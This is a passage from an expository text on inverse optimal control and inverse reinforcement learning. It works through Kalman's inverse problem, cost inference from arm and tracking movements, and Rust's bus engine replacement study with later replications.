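Here $u_t$ is the utility of period $t$, $\alpha$ measures aversion to risk, and $\rho$ measures how much the agent dislikes ups and downs over time. Both parameters are positive and different from 1. When they are equal, the recursion ranks policies by a discounted expected sum, so in the standard problem a single parameter sets both attitudes. When $\rho$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the agent prefers to learn about its future early, even if it can't act on the information, whereas an agent who minimises discounted expected cost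 does not care when it finds out.

With these preferences, adding a constant to tomorrow's value no longer changes today's value by $\gamma$ times that constant, so the simple proof fails. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak transform the equations so that the contraction theorem applies and prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution for several ranges of $\rho$ and $\alpha$.

An agent's behaviour fitting some Bellman equation is therefore not evidence that the agent minimises discounted expected cost. Assuming that it does can lead an observer to infer the wrong costs. An observer who assumes discounted expected cost at $\gamma=0.9$, and sees an owner run a worn machine year after year, will conclude that a replacement costs at least 2.64 times as much as running the worn machine for one period. But the owner who prepares for the worst behaves the same way when the ratio is 2.

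## Steering a noisy system: Kalman's inverse problem

The factory owner chooses between two actions, so an observer with years of records can only put a limit on the ratio of two prices. The observer can learn more from an agent whose action can be any number. If the system is linear and the costs are quadratic, the cost-to-go has a simple formula, and the observer can work backwards from it to a single answer.

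Suppose a helmsman wants to keep a boat on a straight line. The state $x$ is the boat's distance from the line, positive on one side and negative on the other. Every minute the helmsman shifts the boat by $u$, and the waves add a random push $w$ with mean zero and variance $W$:

$$x'=x+u+w,\qquad g(x,u)=qx^2+u^2$$

The weight $q$ expresses how much the helmsman minds being off the line, compared with the effort of steering.

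### A cost-to-go with a formula

We try a cost-to-go of the form $J^*(x)=px^2+c$. The average of $(x+u+w)^2$ is $(x+u)^2+W$, so Bellman's equation becomes

$$px^2+c=\min_u\Big[qx^2+u^2+\gamma\big(p(x+u)^2+pW+c\big)\Big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u+\gamma p(x+u)=0$, or

$$u=-kx,\qquad k=\frac{\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}$$

The helmsman should correct a fixed fraction $k$ of the distance. Engineers call $k$ the gain. Putting this $u$ back into the equation and comparing the terms in $x^2$ gives $p=q+k$, and comparing the constants gives $c=\gamma pW/(1-\gamma)$. The equations for $p$ and $k$ combine into a quadratic with one positive root, which is the correct one because the costs are never negative.

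With $\gamma=0.9$ and $q=0.611$, the solution is $p=1.111$ and $k=0.5$, so the helmsman removes half of the distance every minute. The constant $c$ is 10 if the waves have variance 1 and 40 if they have variance 4. Rougher water raises the expected loss, but the best gain is 0.5 in both cases. A helmsman who is badly wrong about the size of the waves therefore steers as well as one who has measured them. An observer can see how much the boat is thrown about, but cannot infer from the steering rule how much noise the helmsman expects. The shopkeeper's best order, by contrast, does depend on how often customers come.

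In 1960, Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born American engineer, solved the general version, in which the state has several numbers, such as positions and speeds. The cost-to-go is again quadratic and the best control is again a fixed linear function of the state, but a matrix equation named after Riccati replaces the equation for $p$. According to *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017), engineers on the Apollo programme used the new theory almost immediately.

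### From the gain back to the cost

Solving the two equations for $q$ gives

$$q=\frac{k}{\gamma(1-k)}-k$$

An observer who sees a gain of 0.5 and knows that $\gamma$ is 0.9 can conclude that $q$ is 0.611. The helmsman adjusts continuously, so any change in $q$ would change the gain.

The conclusion depends on knowing $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, the same gain would imply $q=1.5$. An impatient helmsman who strongly dislikes being off the line can steer exactly like a patient one who minds it less, so estimating the discount factor from choices takes richer data than a single gain. The conclusion also depends on the assumed form of the cost. The stage cost $(u+0.5x)^2$, unlike the original form, includes a cross term (the product of state and control). A gain of 0.5 makes this cost zero at every step, so that gain is optimal for every discount factor.

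Now suppose the observer sees a gain of 1.5. Ignoring the waves, the boat overshoots the line every minute and ends up half as far away on the other side. The system is stable, and the distance shrinks as fast as with a gain of 0.5. But the optimal gain $\gamma p/(1+\gamma p)$ is below 1 for every nonnegative $p$, so no nonnegative $q$ makes a gain of 1.5 optimal. At $\gamma=0.9$ the inverse formula gives $q=-4.83$, and with that weight the expression in Bellman's equation has a maximum at $u=-1.5x$ instead of a minimum. A more direct objection is that a gain of 0.5 keeps the boat just as close to the line with corrections a third as large, which makes the quadratic penalty on them a ninth as large.

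The observer can therefore test the assumption of optimality here without knowing $q$, but only together with the assumed form of the cost. If a cross term were allowed, the stage cost $(u+1.5x)^2$ would make the overshooting helmsman's steering optimal. If the observer allows any cost at all, no behaviour can count as evidence against optimality.

### Kalman's test

In RAND's *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Robert Kalaba posed the general inverse problem of finding the criteria that would lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman looked for all the performance criteria under which a given control law is optimal. He assumed that the system and the control law are linear and constant over time, that the controller can measure the state, that the cost is quadratic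 with constant coefficients, and that there is a single control variable.

Kalman's answer uses the return difference, an idea from earlier work on feedback circuits. To measure it, an engineer cuts the loop where the control enters the system and feeds in a steady oscillation, which passes through the system and the controller and comes back to the cut. The return difference is the input signal minus the returned signal, divided by the input signal. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency.

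The theorem is about systems in continuous time, so it does not apply to the boat that moves once a minute. For a simple case where it does apply, take a system that drifts away from its target faster the farther off it is, $dx/dt=x+u$, with the control $u=-kx$. Any gain above 1 stabilises it. At frequency $\omega$, the squared size of the return difference is

$$\left|1+\frac{k}{i\omega-1}\right|^2=\frac{\omega^2+(k-1)^2}{\omega^2+1}$$

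which is at least one at every frequency only if $k$ is at least 2. A gain of 3 passes and is optimal for $q=3$. A gain of 1.5 keeps the system stable but fails, so it is optimal for no cost of the kind Kalman considered. The minute-by-minute helmsman failed by steering too hard, whereas this controller fails by steering too gently.

The test needs only the system and the gain. It also has a practical meaning, because engineers had long used feedback to make systems less sensitive to variation in their components, and the return difference measures the reduction. An optimal controller of Kalman's kind does not increase that sensitivity at any frequency.

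A control law that passes the test can be optimal for more than one cost. With one control and two state variables, such as position and speed, the control law contains two gains, but a general quadratic cost on the state has three weights. With ten state variables, there are ten gains and 55 weights. Kalman therefore asked for all the costs that fit, and control theorists spent much of the next two decades describing them. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, used dynamic programming to find necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to produce the same control law, without requiring the system to be linear or the costs quadratic.

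### Noise in the muscles

Neuroscientists use optimal control to explain how people and animals move. They usually guess a cost, compute the movement that minimises it and compare the result with real movements. Inverse optimal control instead estimates the cost from the real movements. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011), participants reached for a bar and could touch it anywhere along its length, so where they touched it gave evidence about what they were minimising. A cost that combined mechanical energy with smoothness of the joint movements fitted the paths better than any single cost the researchers considered or any other weighted combination of those costs. The method can only identify costs that the researchers include, or combinations of them.

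Estimates of this kind are sensitive to what the researcher assumes about noise. In the boat problem, the waves do not depend on the steering. In muscles, the random error grows in proportion to the command, so more forceful movements are less accurate. In an extreme case, a correction of size $u$ brings an error with a standard deviation of $u$. The best gain is then $\gamma p/(1+2\gamma p)$, because large corrections are risky. For an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ and $q=0.444$, this gain is one third. An observer who assumes constant noise and uses the formula for the boat infers a $q$ of 0.222, half the true value, because they mistake the agent's caution about noise for a lack of concern about deviations.

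Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, developed a method for noise that depends on the signal. Their agent also perceives its own movements imperfectly. If the noise were constant, the agent could estimate where its hand is and decide how to move it as two separate problems, but with signal-dependent noise it has to solve them together. The researcher can record where the hand was, but not where the agent thought it was. The method therefore keeps a running estimate of the agent's beliefs and looks for the cost function that makes the recorded movements most probable.

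Schultheis and colleagues simulated arm movements with known costs for effort, final speed and final acceleration, then tried to recover those costs. The root mean squared error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. It rose to 1.766 when the analysis left out the signal-dependent noise, and was still 0.702 when the analysis used constant noise of the correct average size instead. They also fitted the model to a rhesus monkey's reaching movements, and simulations with the fitted costs looked much like the real movements. This is weaker evidence than the test with known costs, because nobody knows the monkey's true costs.

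### Poor eyesight, laziness or a wrong belief

A person who follows a moving target slowly may see it badly, dislike the effort, or expect the target to move differently than it does. Straub and Rothkopf (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*. They reanalysed an experiment in which three people used a computer mouse to follow a blurred blob on a noisy background. The blob took random steps, and the experimenters used six blob widths to vary how visible it was.

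The simplest of their four models contains only an ideal observer, who works out the most probable position of the blob from noisy glimpses. Under this model, poor vision is the only explanation for lag or jitter in the tracking. The second model adds a cursor that the person moves imprecisely, and the third adds a cost of effort. In the fourth, the person may also have a false belief about how the blob moves. An effort cost makes the cursor lag, whereas a false belief that the blob has a velocity makes it overshoot. The researchers also assumed that only visual uncertainty changed across the six widths, while effort costs and the imprecision of movement stayed the same.

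The fourth model predicted the tracking best for all three people, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Two of the people behaved as if the blob had a velocity, which it did not. An analysis that assumed they knew the true odds would have had to explain their overshooting in some other way.

The model estimates could also be checked against an outside measurement, which is rare in this field, because the same people had taken a conventional test of how well they could judge the position of such blobs. For the five easier widths, the ideal-observer model put their visual uncertainty at 3.46 times the value from the conventional test, and the fourth model put it at 2.39 times. The article originally gave these ratios as 1.73 and 1.20, but Straub and Rothkopf reported in a *Correction* (2024) that their code had multiplied by $\sqrt2$ where it should have divided. They consider their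 conclusions unchanged, and the fourth model is still about 30% closer to the conventional measurements. However, its corrected ratio of 2.39 is not the near agreement that 1.20 seemed to show. For the blob that was hardest to see, the ratio was 4.40. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may give up tracking a blob they can hardly see, in which case the effort cost would not be the same for all widths after all.

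Uncertainty can also make an agent appear to have a preference it lacks. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that has to reach a target in a dark room with a light on one side. The agent can judge its own position well only near the light, so it first goes there, away from the target, and then turns back. The paper's method correctly attributed the detour to the agent's poor vision in the dark. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which does not model what the agent can see, wrongly attributed it to a preference for the bright side of the room.

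On four other simulated tasks, including arm reaching and balancing a pole on a cart, the new method's median error was between 11% and 41%, compared with 93% to 382% for the standard method. But the simulated agents planned in the way the new method assumes. Straub and colleagues note that the method would probably be inaccurate for an agent with more complicated beliefs, such as one that thinks it could be in either of two separate places.

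### Estimates that improve with more data

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. Many methods for nonlinear systems lack a proof of this, and they can also get stuck at an answer that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, avoid both problems for the discounted case. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known terms and that the agent is optimal, and they build on the linear programming form of Bellman's equation. For a candidate cost $g$ and cost-to-go $J$, the excess cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

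$$\psi(s,a)=g(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)J(s')-J(s)$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the states are continuous. With the correct $g$ and $J$, the excess is never negative, and it is zero for the optimal action. For the helmsman with $\gamma=0.9$ and $q=0.611$, it is $2(u+0.5x)^2$. The method looks for the $g$ and $J$ that keep $\psi$ nonnegative everywhere and make its average over the recorded actions as small as possible. An extra condition excludes the trivial answer of zero costs. Because the resulting problem is convex, every local minimum is also a global one.

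In a test on 400 linear systems with random quadratic costs and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimates were close to the true weights. Another test, which used recordings of an expert balancing a pendulum, shows why the costs can be useful. When the pendulum started from a position outside the range of the recordings, a controller that used the estimated costs performed better than a neural network trained to copy the expert's actions, even though the pendulum in the recordings differed slightly from the one the method assumed.

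Wang and colleagues prove that the expert's behaviour becomes optimal for the estimated cost as the data grow, but the estimated cost may not be the expert's own. They give the example of an agent that always chooses $a=0$, which is optimal for a stage cost of either $a^2$ or $a^4$. The estimate converges to the true cost, up to scale, only if no other cost of the assumed form fits.

Measurement error can bias the inferred cost even when the cost is unique. Suppose an observer measures the boat's distance from the line with an error of variance 4/9, while the waves have variance 1. Under a gain of 0.5, the true distance settles to a variance of 4/3. An ordinary regression of the helmsman's corrections on the measured distances then gives a gain of 0.375, because part of the measured distance is error to which the helmsman never responded. The inferred $q$ is 0.292, less than half the true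 0.611, and more records make the observer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) corrects for this, provided the observer knows how the measurement errors are distributed. In the boat example, the average squared distance in the records is too large by 4/9, so the observer can subtract that amount. The method makes similar corrections to other averages and uses the known transition probabilities, which link the averages of successive periods. Wang, Ringh and Zhang tested it on 100 linear systems with two state variables and $\gamma=0.9$, scaling each set of three cost weights to length one. The mean errors in the two state weights were within 0.001 of zero, with standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115. These systems were a favourable case because the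 control law had two gains, as many as the cost had free ratios.

### If the agent is not optimal

All these methods look for costs that make the observed behaviour optimal, but no cost of the assumed form does so for the overshooting helmsman. Nakano (2026), in *Inverse Stochastic Control via Generalized Schrödinger Problems*, instead chooses the candidate cost with the smallest suboptimality gap, which is the expected cost of the observed behaviour minus the lowest achievable cost. If the agent is optimal for one of the candidates, the smallest gap is zero. In Nakano's worked example, a controller minimises $10x^2+\theta u^2$ over a fixed period with a true $\theta$ of 1, and the gap is zero only at that value.

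In Nakano's main theorem, every candidate is the sum of a fixed baseline cost and an adjustable part. The theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the smallest gap also equals the amount by which the agent could have lowered the baseline cost without changing its behaviour in any respect that the adjustable part measures.

The theorem is for continuous time and a finite horizon, but the same result holds for the boat. Let the baseline be the effort $u^2$ and the adjustable part $qx^2$. A helmsman with a gain of 1.5 could keep the boat equally close to the line with a gain of 0.5. The gap between his cost and the lowest achievable cost is therefore smallest at $q=0.611$, the weight for which 0.5 is the optimal gain, and it consists entirely of wasted effort. The method so assigns the same cost function to him as to a helmsman with a gain of 0.5. They differ only in the size of the gap,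 which is zero for the helmsman with a gain of 0.5, while the other's cost is 3.3 times the lowest achievable.

The estimate for the overshooting helmsman also depends on which weight we fix at 1. For an optimal agent, we can fix the weight on effort and estimate the weight on distance, or do the reverse, and get an equivalent answer. For this helmsman, fixing the weight on distance at 1 puts the smallest gap at an effort weight of zero, where the optimal gain is 1, so the estimated cost ignores effort. Fixing the weight on effort at 1 instead gives a cost that balances effort against distance. Both estimates come from the same behaviour, and neither cost explains why the boat keeps crossing the line.

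## Bus engines in Madison: inferring costs from replacements

An observer who sees the factory owner replace a worn machine learns only that the replacement price $R$ is at most $(2+\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ times the running cost $c$. A myopic owner ($\gamma=0$) with $R/c=1$ and a patient owner ($\gamma=0.9$) with $R/c=2.6$ can therefore act exactly alike, and the observer can't tell from their records whether an owner had cheap replacements or foresight.

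The same kind of inequality holds in any finite problem. Policy iteration stops when no action improves on the current policy, and an observer can use this stopping condition to find the rewards that would explain a policy $\pi$. Let $r_\pi$ be the list of rewards that $\pi$ earns in each state and $P_\pi$ the matrix of its transition probabilities, and let $r_a$ and $P_a$ be the same objects for an agent who takes action $a$ everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$ and in every state,

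$$r_\pi+\gamma P_\pi V_\pi\;\ge\;r_a+\gamma P_aV_\pi,\qquad V_\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$$

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used this condition to describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the version that Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward depends only on the state. Today's reward is then the same whatever the agent does, and it drops out:

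$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a$$

These inequalities are linear in $r$, so the sum of any two solutions is also a solution. As in the shop, the solutions include a reward of zero everywhere, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls silly but possible. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. That produces a single answer, but the preference is the researcher's and is not evidence about the agent.

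Thirteen years earlier, John Rust had obtained much more from yes-or-no decisions, by using how often the agent chose each action in each state.

### Ten years of maintenance records

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was the superintendent of maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had more than twenty years of experience. Zurcher gave Rust his records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of every repair. When a part fails, it makes sense to replace that part if the bus has low mileage, but at high mileage other parts will probably fail soon, and it may be better to install an engine rebuilt in the company's own workshop.

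Rust based his estimates on the 104 newest buses because the company had moved many of the older ones to quieter routes, a substitute for maintenance that his model leaves out. The data on the newest buses include 8,156 monthly observations, but only 60 of these are engine replacements.

A replacement engine cost $9,499 for the buses bought from 1979 onwards and $7,513 for those bought in 1975. Puzzlingly, the records show that Zurcher replaced the more expensive engines sooner, on average by 57,600 miles and more than a year.

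In Rust's model, the state is the mileage $x$ since the last new engine, sorted into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine, at a cost of $c(x)$, or replaces it, at a cost of $R+c(0)$. The cost $c(x)$ covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's estimate of what the company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers on board. Rust had no figures for any of these, so he could only estimate their total. Adding the same amount to the cost of both actions would not change any decision, so he set $c(0)$ to zero and measured all other operating costs relative to those of a new engine. In the version he relied on most, the cost rises by $\theta/1000$ with each bin.

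### No threshold fits

If mileage is all that matters and costs rise with it, the optimal policy is to replace every engine above a certain mileage and keep every engine below it. But across the whole fleet, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300. These records have zero probability under the optimal policy for any costs the observer tries, so the observer cannot use them to choose between one set of costs and another.

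A statistician could solve the problem for a perfectly rational Zurcher and then allow him random errors. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the solution assumes Zurcher will always choose optimally, when the added errors mean he often will not.

Rust's remedy was to enlarge the state. Zurcher knows more about a bus than the odometer shows, such as whether a driver has reported that it is running smoothly or a component has just failed. He also knows whether the workshop has a free bay and a rebuilt engine in stock. The model represents this information by two numbers each month, $\varepsilon(\text{keep})$ and $\varepsilon(\text{replace})$, which are added to the rewards of the two actions. Only Zurcher sees these numbers, and he sees them before he decides. His policy is still deterministic, but it looks random to an observer who sees only the mileage.

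This solves the statistical problem, but it also makes any single decision optimal for some value of the shocks, so a replacement at 82,400 miles is no evidence against Zurcher's judgement. Only the frequencies of decisions can be evidence against the model, and only if the observer restricts the shocks and the cost function.

### From shocks to probabilities

In terms of rewards, the agent now chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. Rust assumed that the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution (also called a Gumbel distribution), for which

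$$P(\varepsilon\le z)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-z/\sigma-\kappa}\big)$$

The noise scale $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks, and $\kappa\approx0.577$ is a constant that makes their mean zero. This distribution has a convenient property. The best of the totals lies below $z$ only if all of them do, so we multiply their probabilities, which means adding the exponents:

$$P\Big(\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)]\le z\Big)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(z-V(s))/\sigma-\kappa}\big),\qquad V(s)=\sigma\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

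The maximum therefore has the same distribution as a single shock, shifted to have mean $V(s)$. $V(s)$ is the value the agent expects in state $s$ before it sees the shocks. It is higher than the best Q-value because the agent can choose after seeing them. With two equally good actions, $V(s)$ exceeds the best Q-value by $\sigma\ln2$, or about $0.69\sigma$.

To find how often the agent chooses action $a$, take the probability density of $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$ at some level $z$ and multiply it by the probability that every other action falls below $z$. The product is $e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\sigma}$ times the density of the maximum at $z$. A density integrates to one, so adding up over all levels leaves

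$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\sigma}=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

This is a softmax policy, in which an action with Q-value $Q$ has probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\sigma)$. Economists call it the multinomial logit.

The Q-values must themselves allow for future shocks. Rust assumed that this month's shocks affect neither the next month's shocks nor how far the bus travels. Tomorrow's prospects then depend only on tomorrow's mileage, and the Q-values satisfy

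$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Together with the formula for $V$, this is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smooth function that rises when any Q-value rises, and rises by exactly $c$ when all of them rise by $c$. The proof that the ordinary equation has exactly one solution used only these two properties, so the soft equation also has exactly one. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the soft equation becomes Bellman's equation.

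An observer can read differences between Q-values directly from behaviour, because in the ratio of two choice probabilities everything else cancels:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\sigma\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

If an agent replaces the engine in 80% of the months it spends in some state, then replacing is better there by $\sigma\ln4$, or $1.39\sigma$. If it replaces the engine in only 1% of those months, keeping is better by $4.6\sigma$. We can therefore infer an equation from a frequency, whereas we could infer only an inequality from the machine owner's replacement. But the frequencies determine these values only in units of $\sigma$, because doubling all costs and shocks together would leave every probability unchanged. Rust used the known price of an engine to convert his estimates into dollars.

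### The nested fixed point algorithm

No formula gives the costs that best explain the records, so Rust searched for them by computer. His algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for each set of costs it tries.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting. In an average month, 39% of the 1975 buses stayed in the same mileage bin, 60% moved up one bin and about 1% moved up two.

2. Choose a discount factor and trial values for $R$ and $\theta$.

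3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for all 90 mileage bins.

4. Use the softmax formula to calculate the probability of a replacement in each bin. Multiply the probabilities of all the decisions Zurcher actually made. The product is the likelihood of the records under the trial costs.

5. Change the trial values in the direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 3. Stop when no small change raises it further.

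Rust then adjusted the costs and the transition probabilities together in a final round, which hardly changed the costs.

The algorithm repeats step 3 for every set of trial values, so its speed matters. Rust set $\gamma$ to 0.9999 per month, so value iteration would need about 6,900 steps to guarantee halving its error. He finished the calculation with Newton's method, which Rawat and Rust show is the same as policy iteration applied to the soft equation. On a 1980s IBM personal computer, two rounds of Newton's method took one minute, and a full evaluation of the likelihood took four minutes.

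### Hotz and Miller's shortcut

In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the equation again for each trial. The agent has already solved it, and the observer can recover the result from the observed frequencies. In the factory example, the owner now receives shocks with $\sigma=1$ whenever the machine is worn. The observer knows that $\gamma=0.9$ and that a replacement costs 8, sees the owner replace a worn machine 80% of the time, and wants to find the running cost.

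By the softmax formula, the value of having a worn machine is the Q-value of replacing it minus $\ln0.8$. This gives

$$V(\text{worn})=-8+0.9\,V(\text{good})+0.22$$

A good machine still wears out half the time, so $V(\text{good})$ is $9/11$ of $V(\text{worn})$. The two equations give $V(\text{worn})=-29.50$ and $V(\text{good})=-24.14$. The Q-value of replacing is therefore $-29.72$, and the Q-value of running the machine is 1.39 lower, at $-31.11$. The discounted future value accounts for $0.9\times(-29.50)=-26.55$ of this, so the running cost is 4.56.

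The calculation involved no maximisation or search. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that it works whenever the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the noise scale and the payoff of one action in every state. The choice probabilities then determine all the other payoffs.

The shortcut needs good estimates of the choice probabilities in every state. Few buses in Madison ran more than 300,000 miles on one engine, so, as Rust noted, the replacement frequency in a high-mileage bin could be 0 or 1 depending on a single bus. Either value would require taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Researchers can smooth the frequencies, or assume that the costs depend on a few parameters and fit those, but the noise in the frequencies still makes the result less precise than Rust's. Rawat and Rust describe a remedy by Aguirregabiria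 and Mira (2002), who use the estimated costs to calculate new choice probabilities, estimate the costs again from those, and repeat these steps. If the process converges, it gives the same estimates that the nested algorithm would find from the same choices.

### The payoff that someone must assume

The observer of the factory had to know what a replacement costs. Economists call an action with a known payoff a normalising action. An observer can infer only differences between Q-values from behaviour, so without a normalising action or some other restriction, there are more unknown payoffs than equations.

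Suppose installing a machine also costs the factory 2 in lost output, which the observer overlooks. The true replacement cost is then 10, not 8, and the true running cost is 5.32, not 4.56. Both pairs of costs imply that the owner replaces a worn machine exactly 80% of the time, so the observer can't tell them apart with any amount of data on this factory.

Whether the mistake matters depends on the prediction. If the price of a machine rises by 2, both pairs imply that the owner will replace worn machines 61% of the time. But if the supplier switches to a poorer model that always wears out after one period, the observer predicts a replacement rate of 51%, while the owner's true costs imply 41%. The observer can't tell from the records which of the two predictions is correct.

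Kang calls the assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that an observer who fixes one payoff in each state can still fit any behaviour in which every action sometimes occurs. But Rawat and Rust are concerned with whether the inferred rewards are the true ones and whether they predict behaviour in a new environment, which requires the assumed payoff to be correct. Machine learning researchers call the same freedom in the rewards "reward shaping".

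Rust estimated $R$ in units of $\sigma$ and brought in the dollar price of an engine only afterwards, although Kang gives his model as an example in which that price is the known payoff. Rust could estimate $R$ without the price because he assumed that costs follow a simple curve starting from zero, which left him with two unknown cost parameters instead of ninety.

### What Rust found

With $\gamma=0.9999$ and costs that rise in a straight line with mileage, a new engine costs $11.7\sigma$ for the newer buses and $10.1\sigma$ for the 1975 buses. Dividing the dollar prices by these figures gives a $\sigma$ of \$810 for the newer buses and \$746 for the 1975 buses. Rust calculated that Zurcher behaved as if each additional 5,000 miles raised the monthly cost of a newer bus by \$3.75 and that of a 1975 bus by \$1.70, though the printed estimates for the newer buses imply \$3.91. At \$3.75 per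 5,000 miles, a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost \$225 a month more to run than one with a new engine.

According to Rust, Zurcher replaced the more expensive engines sooner because he believed that the newer buses' costs rose more than twice as fast. This is plausible, but the model allows few other explanations. A higher engine price combined with earlier replacement leads almost inevitably to an estimate that costs rise faster. The records would have looked similar if the company had simply had a policy of keeping its newest buses in better condition. The estimates of $\theta$ are also imprecise, at 4.83 (standard error 1.79) for the newer buses and 2.29 (standard error 0.64) for the older ones.

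Rust could ask Zurcher himself, a source of evidence that most such studies lack. Rust showed him several curves for the chance of a replacement at each mileage, and Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles. These came from the patient model with costs that rise in a straight line or with the square root of mileage. Zurcher also said maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. Rust used these conversations to choose between cost functions, so they are not an independent test of his final choice.

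Engine prices, like Danish car taxes, had hardly varied, so Rust used the model to calculate the expected number of replacements at a range of prices, once with $\gamma=0.9999$ and once with $\gamma=0$. The two curves agree at the price Zurcher actually faced, because both models were fitted to data at that price. At other prices they diverge, and the myopic model ($\gamma=0$) predicts a much stronger response to price. To forecast its demand for engines at those prices, the company would therefore need to know whether Zurcher was myopic or forward-looking.

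### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

Rust could not estimate the discount factor $\gamma$ with any precision. A higher engine price and a lower $\gamma$ both delay replacement, so the two effects are hard to tell apart in the records, and values from 0.98 to 0.999999 fit about equally well. He could still compare 0.9999 with 0, the value for an owner who replaces an engine only when this month's costs justify it.

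The comparison uses the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if Zurcher really was myopic and the rest of the model is correct. The statistic is 4.76 for the newer buses (p = 0.029) and 3.75 for the 1975 buses (p = 0.053). Pooling all the buses gives 12.8 (p ≈ 0.0004), and Rust concluded that the data clearly reject the myopic model. But the pooled model assumes that both kinds of bus have the same costs, and Rust's own tests reject that assumption.

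The economist Christopher Ferrall later repeated the analysis with new software. In the 2021 version of Ferrall's *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, new code for reading the raw files put about ten monthly mileage steps for the 1975 buses in different bins, and the p-value for those buses rose from 0.053 to 0.078. The 2023 version covers all three samples and traces the discrepancy to Rust's program, which rounded mileage up when it should have rounded down and so gave the wrong distance in months with a new engine. Correcting this changes 33 of the 4,292 observations on the 1975 buses, but it shifts the fit of the patient and myopic models by almost the same amount. The p-values for the three samples become 0.029, 0.052 and 0.0003. With the original rounding, the new software reproduces Rust's results exactly.

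The later version is more reliable because it identifies the error and checks the software against the original data. It leaves Rust's calculation intact. But for the 1975 buses, the p-value is above 0.05 in Rust's paper and in both of Ferrall's versions, so "clearly" was too strong for that group. The two groups provide stronger evidence together. If each group has its own costs but Zurcher has one discount factor, the two statistics add up to 8.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.004.

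These p-values all assume that costs rise linearly, and that assumption matters far more than the rounding. Rust also fitted other cost functions. The table shows how much higher the log-likelihood is at $\gamma=0.9999$ than at $\gamma=0$. A difference of 1.92 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

| Cost function | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 5.49 | 8.60 |
| Straight line | 2.36 | 1.87 |
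| Square root | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Cubic | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Any function | 0 | 0 |

The hyperbolic function gives the strongest evidence against myopia, but it fits the records worst. Rust considered the square root as good a choice as the straight line, and the square root fits slightly better. With the square root, the p-value is about 0.10 for the newer buses and 0.22 for the 1975 buses. The patient model has almost no advantage once the cost function can bend freely, and the two models fit equally well if costs can take any value in each bin.

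In the factory example, an owner who replaces worn machines 80% of the time has a running cost of 4.56 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but $8+1.39$, or 9.39, if $\gamma$ is 0. Similarly, any replacement frequencies can be optimal for either a patient or a myopic Zurcher, given a different set of costs for each.

The result also depends on Rust's assumption that the shocks are independent over time. This assumption fails if a full workshop delays several replacements for months, as can happen. Under the patient model, Rust's test rejects independence for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15). The evidence against myopia is therefore stronger for the newer buses, where the patient model is more doubtful. However, the myopic model fails the same test in both groups.

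A better argument against myopia, which Rust made in a footnote, is that $\gamma=0$ implies an implausibly steep rise in operating costs. A myopic manager would pay $9,499 for an engine only if it saved roughly that much within the month. Rust's myopic estimates imply that a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, compared with $225 under the patient model. The myopic figure also conflicts with Zurcher's statement that costs rise slowly.

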